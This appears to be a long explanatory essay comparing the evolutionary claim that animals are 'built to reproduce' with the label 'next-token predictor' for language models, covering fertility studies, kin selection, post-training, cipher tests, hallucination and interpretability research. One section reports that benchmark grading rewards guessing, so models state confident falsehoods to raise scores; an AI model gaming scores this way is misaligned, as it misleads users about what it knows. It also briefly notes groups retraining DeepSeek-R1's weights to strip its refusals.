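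Where wealth is inherited, having fewer children could lead to more grandchildren. *An Adaptive Model of Human Reproductive Rate Where Wealth Is Inherited* (Mace, 2000) examines the Gabbra, camel herders in northern Kenya, among whom wealthier people have more children. Suppose a son needs 15 camels to marry, and his father owns 40. Two sons would inherit 20 each and could both marry, but four would inherit 10 each and none could, so the father would have more grandchildren with two sons. Mace modelled which combination of family size and inheritance would give herders the most expected grandchildren, and whether changes such as lower mortality or higher child-rearing costs would make smaller families the best choice.

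If schooling and money do for modern families what camels do for the Gabbra, having few children today could maximise a parent's descendants over several generations. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this with 7,107 men living in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. They found that men with fewer children did not have more grandchildren. Children from smaller families had more education and higher incomes, but they did not have enough extra children to make up for having fewer siblings.

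Grandchildren might be too early a generation to look at. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed families for longer. They also thought the Albuquerque sample might be biased, because its recruiters had approached men opportunistically. Their own study began with 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and they used national registers to find these people's descendants up to 2009. By then almost all the children and grandchildren had been born, and many of the great-grandchildren.

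Goodman and her colleagues needed a measure that combined several generations. They estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, based on age, sex and current number of children. They multiplied this estimate by the fraction of genes the descendant was expected to share with the original cohort member (for example, a half for a child and a quarter for a grandchild), then added up the results.

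This total rose in nearly a straight line across the whole range of family sizes, among people from both richer and poorer backgrounds. If small families were the better long-term strategy, it should have peaked at some moderate number of children. The cohort averaged 1.7 children, far below the number that would have left the most descendants.

The number of children also correlated at 0.84 with the long-term total. Some correlation is inevitable, because people must have children to have grandchildren. The straight line is more informative, because a strong advantage for small families would have bent it downwards.

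Small families had educational benefits, but these did not lead to more descendants. Cohort members whose parents had seven or more children got school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those whose parents had one or two. Part of the advantage reached the great-grandchildren, although it faded. The size of the original family accounted for 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among the children but only 0.3 per cent among the great-grandchildren.

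Neither study could assign people to have large or small families. Parents with good health or helpful relatives may have more children and also raise them more successfully, which would hide some of the disadvantage of a large family. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* mentions studies of hunter-gatherers in which the children of more fertile mothers did better, not worse. But parents of two would have as many grandchildren as parents of four only if each of their children had twice as many children, and a hidden disadvantage that large seems unlikely. It's less clear how far the result applies beyond Sweden. Bolund et al. (2017) contrast it with findings elsewhere, and Goodman and colleagues themselves call for similar studies in other countries.

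### Running old dispositions in new places

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, offered an explanation for such results in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). They argued that organisms are adaptation executors rather than fitness maximisers. Selection left people with dispositions, such as a taste for sweet food, sexual desire and a wish for the respect of others, that led to more offspring in the conditions in which they evolved. People go on acting on these dispositions whether or not doing so still leads to more offspring.

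The two accounts make different predictions when conditions change. A man who acted as if to maximise his number of descendants would be eager to donate to sperm banks, since he might have children whom other people would raise. Most men show no interest, and many clinics pay their donors. An adaptation executor who desires sex but does not want another child to support will use contraception as soon as it is available. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) mainly uses the example of our taste for sugar and fat, which guided people to scarce and valuable food but now leads many of them to eat too much. Astral Codex Ten uses the example of a monk who vows celibacy even though his brain evolved because it promoted reproduction.

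"He is executing an adaptation" can be made to explain any behaviour. To explain why a couple has two children, we would need to know which disposition they are acting on and what in their surroundings triggers it. Kaplan and colleagues propose such an explanation. For most of human history, people had no wealth beyond food and their own bodies and skills. Better-fed women conceived sooner, and breastfeeding delayed the next pregnancy, so births followed the supply of food. Money has no such effect on the body. But parents remain sensitive to how much their children would gain from learning, and where education raises earnings, this leads them to spend more on each child, have fewer, and start later.

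This account is specific enough to predict which people should delay having children. Kaplan and colleagues found a good deal of support for it in American data, but they don't consider their tests definitive, partly because they ran some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses.

Human behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects reproduction in particular environments, reply that people often behave in ways that increase their number of descendants. In many traditional herding societies, men who control more livestock have more wives and children, according to Kaplan and Lancaster (2003). *When fecundity does not equal fitness* cites evidence that children survive best when the gaps between births are moderate, and that having twins benefits a mother's long-term reproduction only where resources are plentiful and fairly constant. The study itself uses Finnish church records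 covering three generations in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and reports that having more offspring reduced how well those offspring did.

These findings support the as-if claim in those societies, but not the claim about aims. A herder who wants status, sex and a secure old age would also acquire cattle and wives, even if he never thought about how many descendants he would have. The findings are also consistent with the idea of adaptation executors, because dispositions that evolved among people living in small groups should still work fairly well in similar conditions. Even in those societies, behaviour doesn't perfectly match the as-if claim. Kaplan and Lancaster report suggestive evidence that some herders marry fewer wives than they could afford so as to leave each child a larger inheritance, and may have fewer descendants as a result.

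The two schools disagree less about modern societies than their slogans suggest. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that behavioural ecologists have generally assumed that people in industrial populations don't maximise their fitness. The schools still disagree about method. The anthropologist Donald Symons argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that we learn little about what people's dispositions evolved to do by counting their children. He is right about modern cities, where a disposition may have lost its old effect. But Parker and Werren got their results by counting offspring, and this method can also show when an old disposition has stopped working, as it did in Sweden.

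### Copies of genes instead of offspring

"Built to reproduce" has a more serious problem with worker honeybees, which seldom lay eggs and spend their lives raising the queen's young. Selection could not have produced them if all that counted was an individual's own offspring. In 1964 Hamilton explained such cases by counting copies of genes. A gene that leads an animal to help a relative can spread if

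r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and r is their relatedness, the extra chance that the relative carries the same gene because of their shared ancestry. Full siblings in most animals have a relatedness of a half. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can have three more satisfies the rule, since half of three is 1.5. Biologists call this kin selection.

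The gene's-eye view extends this way of counting to all of evolution. George Williams set it out in 1966, and Dawkins popularised it ten years later in *The Selfish Gene*. Bodies die, and sexual reproduction breaks up their combinations of genes every generation, but copies of a gene can last for thousands of generations. We can therefore ask which of a gene's effects have caused it to leave more copies than its rivals. Usually these effects help the body survive and breed, because all the genes in a body mostly reach the next generation by the same route.

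The exceptions gave the idea some of its best support. A male mouse normally passes each of his two versions of a gene to half of his offspring. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it and so can reach 90 per cent or more of a male's offspring. Suppose it also reduces his offspring from 10 to 8. It would still reach about 7 of them, while an ordinary gene in a normal male would reach 5 of 10, so it would spread even though its carriers left fewer offspring. Biologists call such stretches of DNA selfish genetic elements, and someone who assumed that selection always favours what is good for the animal would not have expected them.

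Critics say that the gene's-eye view leaves out too much. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares it to explaining language models by next-token prediction alone, and argues that genes work only as parts of an organised genome. A selfish element can disrupt that organisation, so understanding the result requires following selection on the whole genome as well as on the element. The paper also argues that an embryo's development depends on its surroundings and on how its cells are arranged in space, neither of which is contained in a list of genes. It recommends the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, and interactors, such as whole organisms, which interact with their environment and so determine which replicators succeed.

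The criticism about development is right, but it counts mainly against a claim that many users of the gene's-eye view don't make. We need to know how many offspring receive the t haplotype to explain why it spread, but counting a gene's copies doesn't help explain how a mouse grows a leg, which requires knowing about cells, signals and tissues. Dawkins separated replicators from the "vehicles" that carry them in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), so accepting Hull's distinction doesn't require abandoning the gene's-eye view. Grzankowski and colleagues go too far when they report general agreement that the view no longer provides sufficient resources for explaining evolution. The calculation for the t haplotype still explains its spread, although a full account would also include how its harm to the mouse limits that spread.

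The gene's-eye view changes the objective in "built to reproduce" from having offspring to leaving more copies of genes. Having offspring is only the most common way of doing that. This is still a claim about what selection favoured in the past, not about what a worker bee wants.

### When the objective predicts the behaviour

The claim that an animal is "built to reproduce" predicts its behaviour best in conditions like those in which selection acted. Allen Herre found evidence of this in 1987 when he compared 13 species of fig wasp in Panama. In some species a mother is usually alone in her fig, while in others mothers often share. Mothers adjusted the sex ratio of their offspring to sharing more accurately in species where sharing was common. All 13 species had evolved under selection for offspring, so to predict which would adjust most accurately in a shared fig, Herre also needed to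 know how often their ancestors had shared one.

Selection must also have been strong enough to produce the behaviour. In the example of two mothers with 20 eggs each, laying 10 sons instead of 5 reduces a mother's success by 11 per cent, but laying 4 instead of 5 reduces it by less than 1 per cent. Selection will remove the large error much more reliably than the small one. We should therefore expect wasps to produce far more daughters than sons when two mothers share a host, but we have much less reason to expect exactly 25 per cent sons.

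The behaviour should also be narrow. A wasp determines the sex of an egg by fertilising it or not, and selection can act on that one step without changing much else. The size of a human family depends on when people finish their education, whom they meet, what housing costs, whether they use contraception and how many children their friends have. Selection never shaped a single disposition that adjusts family size to all of these factors so as to leave the most descendants. A couple's ages and the number of children they want would be more useful for predicting how many they will have.

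## Testing "next-token predictor" against what language models do

Whether "next-token predictor" correctly describes what language models are trained to do is disputed, because companies keep training them after pretraining, partly for goals other than prediction. The description of humans as "built to reproduce" doesn't have this problem, since its claim about the objective is true. We therefore need to ask whether "next-token predictor" is accurate before we ask what we can predict from it.

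### Is the label true?

Kelsey Piper argues in The Argument that "next-token predictor" is a false description of current assistants. To show what a pure text predictor is like, she installed a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with no post-training. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it added "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and more invented history, rather than naming Rutherford B. Hayes. When she asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, it continued the request as a story about a Mrs Taylor who no longer answered the question. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini follow such instructions. They will even write grammatical but very surprising text on request, which Piper thinks is odd for a system that can only produce the likeliest token. She concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see comes from the later stages of training.

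The demonstration shows that a pretrained model may not answer a question, but it doesn't show how much post-training contributes. GPT-2 is far smaller than the models behind current assistants, and Piper calls it very weak. A large pretrained model will often answer the same question if the prompt looks like a quiz with the earlier answers filled in, because an answer is then the likely continuation. The surprising text is weak evidence too, since a request for surprising text is likely to be followed by some. A fairer test would compare one large model before and after post-training.

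A reader replied below the article that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. Fine-tuning only "shifts the distribution of predictions", the reader wrote, and almost all the information is in the pretrained model anyway. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) contains a formal version of the first point. Suppose that developers score each whole answer with a reward, r, and penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities. The best possible result of this training is

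new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The trained model is still a set of probabilities over texts, which the training has reweighted.

But reweighting can change nearly all of a model's output. Suppose the pretrained model gives a correct proof 1 per cent of the time, a correct proof earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the probability of a correct proof by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling, so the new model gives a correct proof 99.6 per cent of the time. The description "only shifts the predictions" is true of both this model and one that training has barely changed.

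Piper and her reader are mostly making different claims, hers about the training objective and the reader's about the output. The reader is right that an assistant still produces probabilities for the next token, from which a program picks one. Piper is right that the objective changes, but only for part of post-training. When developers train a model on instructions paired with good responses, it learns to predict the tokens of those responses, usually with the same loss as in pretraining. Her examples of following instructions therefore only weakly support her conclusion.

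Reinforcement learning supports it better. The model writes a whole answer, a program or a second model scores it, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. There is no existing text to match, so a new proof can score as well as one from a textbook. After this training, a token's probability is just the chance that the model will write it, and no longer estimates how often the token comes next in any body of text.

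Even pretraining isn't always limited to predicting the next token. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was also trained to predict several tokens ahead.

### A new function or a larger system

Grzankowski and colleagues reach a conclusion like Piper's by asking what language models are for. On their account, a thing gets a new function when people use it for a new purpose and its makers then improve it for that purpose. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it a better toy, so it is now a toy. WD-40 began as a way to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems to have left the basic product much the same, so its function is still to displace water. Language models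 are more like Play-Doh, because developers improve them for new uses by training them to answer questions and give advice.

This is a good reason to judge an assistant by whether its answers are right, and to count a false answer as a failure even when it is a likely continuation. But it is little evidence of how well the assistant will do. WD-40 loosens a rusty hinge regardless of its function, and the makers of Play-Doh could have redesigned it as a toy and still made a bad toy.

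Grzankowski and his co-authors also compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so the label alone can't explain why only the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. But a defender of the label could answer that one model learned to predict text about baseball and the other text about baking, which explains the difference rather well. Parker could predict how long a dung fly would mate only after measuring its search time, and a claim about a language model's training objective likewise needs to include the text it learned from.

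Their comparison with the gene's-eye view of evolution is about organisation. They argue that token-by-token prediction assembles a paragraph, but describing the assembly leaves out the structure that makes the paragraph a sensible answer. They conclude that a model is a next-token predictor and also a device that maps networks of tokens. The parallel is loose, because rival versions of a gene compete to leave copies and the tokens in a sentence don't. The word "also" is misleading too, because a model that has learned how sentences fit together uses this to predict the next token, which makes the mapping part of how it predicts. The philosophers quote Murray Shanahan, a defender of the label, who seems to see it this way. He calls next-token prediction an "engineering fact" about these models and finds it noteworthy that it is enough to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems.

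Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that a model is mechanically a next-token predictor but distinguishes its training objective from the system that people use. In many products, software reads some of the model's output as commands, such as a database query, carries them out, and adds the results to the text from which the model predicts. GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The scores didn't all come from the same model, so the tools may not account for the whole gap. In Lin's other example, which uses a single model, GPT-4 answered questions about current facts between 32.6 and 49.0 per cent more accurately when its prompt included search results.

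"Next-token predictor" describes GPT-4 equally well with and without the search results, so nobody could predict that improvement from the description. Post-training changes a model's weights, so removing a product's filters doesn't undo it. Lin gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose official app has filters that interrupt answers on topics such as the Tiananmen protests. The weights themselves also produce refusals, and other groups had to retrain or edit them to get answers.

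### Why "one token at a time" rules out so little

Someone who accepts all this may still think that a system which emits one token at a time can't do anything very clever. The rule that gave us the loss on a whole text, the chain rule of probability, also shows why this doesn't follow. For any text of n tokens,

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a writer only ever writes "red wine" (30 per cent of the time), "red car" (20 per cent) and "blue car" (50 per cent). She starts with "red" half the time and follows "red" with "wine" 60 per cent of the time. A program that draws a first word and then a second with these probabilities will produce "red wine" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the other two texts as often as she does.

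Any distribution over texts can be expressed as next-word probabilities, including the distribution of answers that a good physicist would give in an exam. She may plan a whole paragraph before writing it, but her answers still have next-word probabilities, and a machine with those probabilities would write each answer as often as she would. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) remark in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, statistically, the autocomplete view of language models matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

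The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but not that a machine can calculate them. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that states a large number and then its prime factors. A program can easily write such sentences by choosing two primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to produce the number first and then factor it, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer when the primes are large enough. The order of writing therefore matters for some tasks, although a person who had to write the number first would have the same problem.

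### What next-token training can and can't teach

A model also has to learn the probabilities, and Cao and Vempala prove that learning to predict one token at a time can teach it to write a coherent page. They imagine a test that reads the k tokens after some opening and flags any continuation that breaks a rule, such as one with an invalid step in algebra. Suppose the test flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, by a margin a. Making the flagged continuations less probable would then lower the model's average loss per token by at least a²/4k. So if no model of about that size can have a noticeably lower loss, no such test can exist.

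The proof describes reaching this point by training a series of networks, each slightly larger than the last, until the extra size lowers the loss by less than the amount in the formula. For a margin of 0.1 and a stretch of 10 tokens, that amount is 0.00025 nats. A flaw that is clear in the text can therefore correspond to a very small difference in loss.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It covers recurrent networks, which carry a running memory from token to token, whereas today's assistants mostly use transformers, which can access earlier tokens directly. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss a network of that size can have, which ordinary training may not do, and it covers only tests that a network of limited size could carry out. The required network size grows moderately with k, but the limit on running time grows extremely fast. For 10 tokens and a margin of 0.1,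 that limit includes 10,240 raised to a power proportional to 1,000. The proof shows that learning one token at a time can teach longer structure under these assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that a real model has learned it.

There are also simple tasks on which next-token training fails, such as one that Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan described in 2024. The model gets a map on which several roads lead out from a central town, each through its own string of villages. It also gets a destination at the end of one road, and must list the stops in order from the town. Only the first stop is hard, because finding it means tracing the right road back from the destination. After that, the model can read each stop off the map from the one before.

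*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains what goes wrong. During training the model always sees the correct earlier stops, so it quickly learns to copy the next one from the map. This makes most of its predictions right without teaching it to trace the road, and the remaining errors teach it too little about choosing the first stop. When it has to write the whole route itself, it guesses which road to take. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) reports that accuracy falls to chance, and that training a model to predict several tokens ahead can help.

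A model with this extra training can still write its route one stop at a time, so the failure comes from what the training rewarded rather than from the form of the output.

### Predicting mistakes from the objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the pretraining objective to predict where language models would make mistakes. They reasoned about models much as biologists reason about animals, by asking what process shaped them and under what conditions. Because pretraining rewards the prediction of internet text, they expected models to do better on tasks that are common in such text than on rare tasks that are no harder. They also expected models to do better when the right answer is a likely string of words, even if the input fully determines the answer.

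One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online. A shift of 1 is the obvious example, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts and less than 3 per cent with any other shift. Other pairs of tasks gave similar results.

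| Task for GPT-4 | Common version | Correct | Rarer version | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers is a useful check, because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 was right 82 per cent of the time in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order. Its results on shift ciphers fit less neatly, because it did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained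 a different mix of documents.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-4 decodes a cipher more accurately when the answer is a likely sentence. The test began with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Another model replaced some words with less likely ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and most of the words were then shuffled to make a third set. The cipher shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps for all three kinds of sentence. GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was a shuffled one.

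Bayes' rule shows why we might expect this. The probability of an answer given a coded message is proportional to how well it fits the message times how likely it is in general. Suppose a model decodes imperfectly, so that the correct but strange sentence seems to fit only nine times as well as a familiar one. If the familiar sentence is a hundred times as common, it is still more probable, by 100 to 9. To a perfect decoder, the familiar sentence wouldn't fit at all, so it wouldn't matter how common it was. The researchers don't claim that a model does this calculation, only that its mistakes should look as if it did.

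People would probably also find it easier to decode a sentence that makes sense, because they can guess a word from its neighbours. The effect of likely answers is therefore not peculiar to systems that learn by predicting text. The difference between shifts of 3 and 2 is better evidence, because someone who can count back three letters can count back two. McCoy and colleagues gave the models plain requests without asking them to work step by step, and claimed only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that any was impossible.

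### Repeating the test on a reasoning model

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave an early version some of the same tasks. The model did much better, especially on the rare tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely.

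The gap between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared for o1. Since it got almost everything right, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so the first letter didn't help with sorting, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the shift cipher task used unlikely sentences, o1 did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

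The length of o1's reasoning also revealed a difference that was barely visible in its accuracy. OpenAI hid the reasoning but reported its length in tokens. On acronyms, o1 was right 100 per cent of the time with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that a good prediction has to consider every kind of training a model has had. They expected o1 to be good at step-by-step tasks because of its reinforcement learning, and to still do better with likely text because of its pretraining. Both expectations were right, but "next-token predictor" suggests only the second.

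*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a way of generating better instructions for a model and found that it improved decoding more on rare shifts than on common ones. The models therefore struggled with rare shifts partly because they failed to apply a decoding method that they could carry out when given clear instructions.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the results of policy studies. The models' accuracy had no clear relation to how often other researchers had cited a study, though they should have done better on famous studies if they were reciting what they had read. They were right only 39 per cent of the time on one of the best-known results in behavioural economics, from a study of fines for parents who collect their children late from daycare. Parents in that study came late more often after the fines began, the opposite of what most people would guess.

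This counts against the idea that models look up well-known results. Models could still be favoring likely answers, since "fines reduce lateness" is a much more natural thing to write than its opposite. Journal citations are also only a rough guide to how often a result appears in training text.

### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Kalai and colleagues use the training objective to explain a more serious kind of mistake, the confident falsehoods that researchers call hallucinations. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

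Suppose a model has never read when a certain person was born. A text that starts to state the birthday will go on to give a date, so the model minimizes its expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 dates. A date sampled from that distribution will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that answered "I don't know" would avoid the error, but it would have a higher loss on texts that give the date.

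A result from Alan Turing lets us estimate how often this happens. In a sample from a large population, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, about 20 per cent of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. We should then expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The exact theorem subtracts a few corrections from this figure, which come to about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples and a model whose probabilities are accurate on average.

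Birthdays are a special case of a more general bound. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half random false ones, and use the model to sort them, by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of valid answers / number of wrong answers) − δ

The third term is small for birthdays, because each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from being accurate on average, and pretraining tends to make it small. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will therefore write false ones, even if its training data contained no mistakes.

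Kalai and colleagues point out that this argument applies to any model fitted to a body of text, not only to models that predict one token at a time, so a diffusion model that fitted the same text equally well would have the same problem. If someone says that a chatbot makes things up because it is a next-token predictor, we could predict the errors better by saying instead that it was fitted to text in which many facts appear only once.

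The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable for assistants. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would be a poor model of text. The paper therefore gives a second argument, about grading, for why the problem survives post-training. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper used this kind of grading.

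"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 90 per cent sure of its answer can then expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points, the same as for "I don't know", so it gains by answering only when it is more than 90 per cent sure.

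Guessing certainly raises scores on the usual tests. It may also explain why current assistants hallucinate, but that depends on how closely companies train their models towards such scores, which the arithmetic doesn't show. If it does explain this, the falsehoods that remain after post-training come partly from a reward for correct answers, and someone who knew only about next-token prediction would miss that cause.

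### Predictions that turned out wrong

Some people have used the label to predict what language models would never be able to do. One such prediction is that an early mistake should spoil everything that follows, because a model can't delete a token once it has written it. "Embers of Autoregression" lists the inability to modify earlier text among the effects of next-token training.

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a direct test on models from two open families, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. The models received unfinished reasoning on difficult multiple-choice questions, including some incorrect reasoning from weaker models. Stronger models often corrected the error when they could continue reasoning, but they often repeated the weaker model's wrong answer when they had to answer at once. A model can't change the earlier tokens, but if it has room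 to continue, it can write that they were mistaken.

A language model that works in tokens can still count letters. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word "DEEPSEEK" as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K. Asked in ten attempts how many Ds the word contains, it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which its makers trained to reason, also works in tokens, but it spells the word out one letter at a time and reliably finds one D.

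Lin offers AlphaEvolve as a counterexample to another claim people make, that a text predictor can only give back an average of what it has read. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly proposes solutions and a program scores them. Researchers applied it to 67 math problems, and it matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. Much of this success is due to the scoring program, which can pick out a rare good idea from many bad ones, but the language model still had to propose the good ideas. Lin expects the method to work less well where answers can't be checked automatically.

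In Piper's own, more ordinary example from 2026, Claude was changing the code of a video game for her while she worked on her article. When the game crashed, she told Claude that she had saved a picture of the error message. Claude found the picture on her computer, read the message and fixed the fault. For the reader who defended the label, Claude added a feature to a program but also introduced bugs that took so long to find that it saved no work. These two cases don't show how often such jobs succeed, but the label "next-token predictor" gave no reason to expect Piper's result.

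Piper instead recommends predicting that Claude will do what a very smart and motivated person would do, at least for most tasks on a computer. That is good advice for someone deciding whether to give Claude a broken game to fix. It would have been bad advice about GPT-4 and ciphers, because any smart person who can undo a shift of 3 can also undo a shift of 2. It would also mislead someone into trusting a model's account of the daycare study because the study is famous. That person would do better to look the study up, since the true result sounds less likely than the false one.

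## Checking the label against what happens inside a language model

Some people who call a language model a next-token predictor mean that it picks each word by checking which words usually follow the last few. Researchers can test this claim about the model's mechanism because they can read every number in a running network, change any of them, and run it again. The model's training and the form of its output can't settle the claim, because neither shows how the model picks a word.

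### Changing an internal pattern

As a language model processes a text, each layer of the network adds to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something in the text. One way is to use a probe, a small separate program trained to predict a fact about the text, such as the length of the current line, from the numbers alone.

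A successful probe shows that the network's internal numbers contain the information, but not that the network uses it. You can roughly judge a car's speed from its engine noise, but muffling the noise wouldn't slow the car. Researchers therefore alter the pattern the probe found and check whether the output changes as they expect.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To find out, the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something specific, such as Texas. By tracing how these features affected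 one another, they found a route from Dallas to Austin through Texas.

They then returned to the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced its pattern for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". The replacement is stronger evidence because damage can spoil an answer for many reasons, as Jonas and Kording found when they disabled transistors, but is unlikely to produce the right answer to a different question. The model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas.

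### Where a line should end

Many texts, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, have lines of a fixed maximum width. A line break is a token like any other, so pretraining rewards a model for predicting it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They replaced the line breaks in a collection of prose to give maximum widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

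A person can see when a line is full, but the model receives only token numbers, which don't include each token's character count. In one test text with a limit of 50 characters per line, the last line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight were left, so the correct next token was a line break. To predict the line break reliably, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the width of the earlier lines, and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

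The counting begins in the first layers, in attention heads, the parts of the network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Several heads each make a rough estimate. In effect, a head multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average token length, and then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The heads cover different stretches of the line, and the network adds their results. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97 per cent.

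Gurnee and colleagues averaged the network's internal numbers for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve, almost all of it within six dimensions. The network doesn't store the count as a single quantity that rises with each character, which would be simplest, even though a probe for such a quantity accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variation. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct using only six dimensions. With a single quantity, 150 counts would be too close together to tell apart unless some of the values were enormous, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150.

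The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which the model stores on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. Some attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The two then match best when the line is almost full, whatever its width. One of these heads responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish them. Near the end of the network, the space remaining and the length of the likely next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate most cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

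Interventions supported this account. Removing the six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. The researchers could also change whether the model ended the line in the "aluminum" text by replacing the count of 42 with the average pattern for other counts.

They also used their account to find characters that interfere with the model's predictions. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks a position in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" in the "aluminum" text disrupted the prediction of a line break, even though it did not make the line longer. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few most disruptive pairs were mainly code symbols, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break.

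Astral Codex Ten cites this study as evidence that a network trained to predict tokens needn't work by looking up which token tends to follow which. The study supports that well for line breaks, but it doesn't explain parts of the mechanism, such as how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. The geometrical description may also be too simple. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing an idealised version of the curve from one layer had little effect on line breaks at normal widths, though errors increased on wider lines.

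### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

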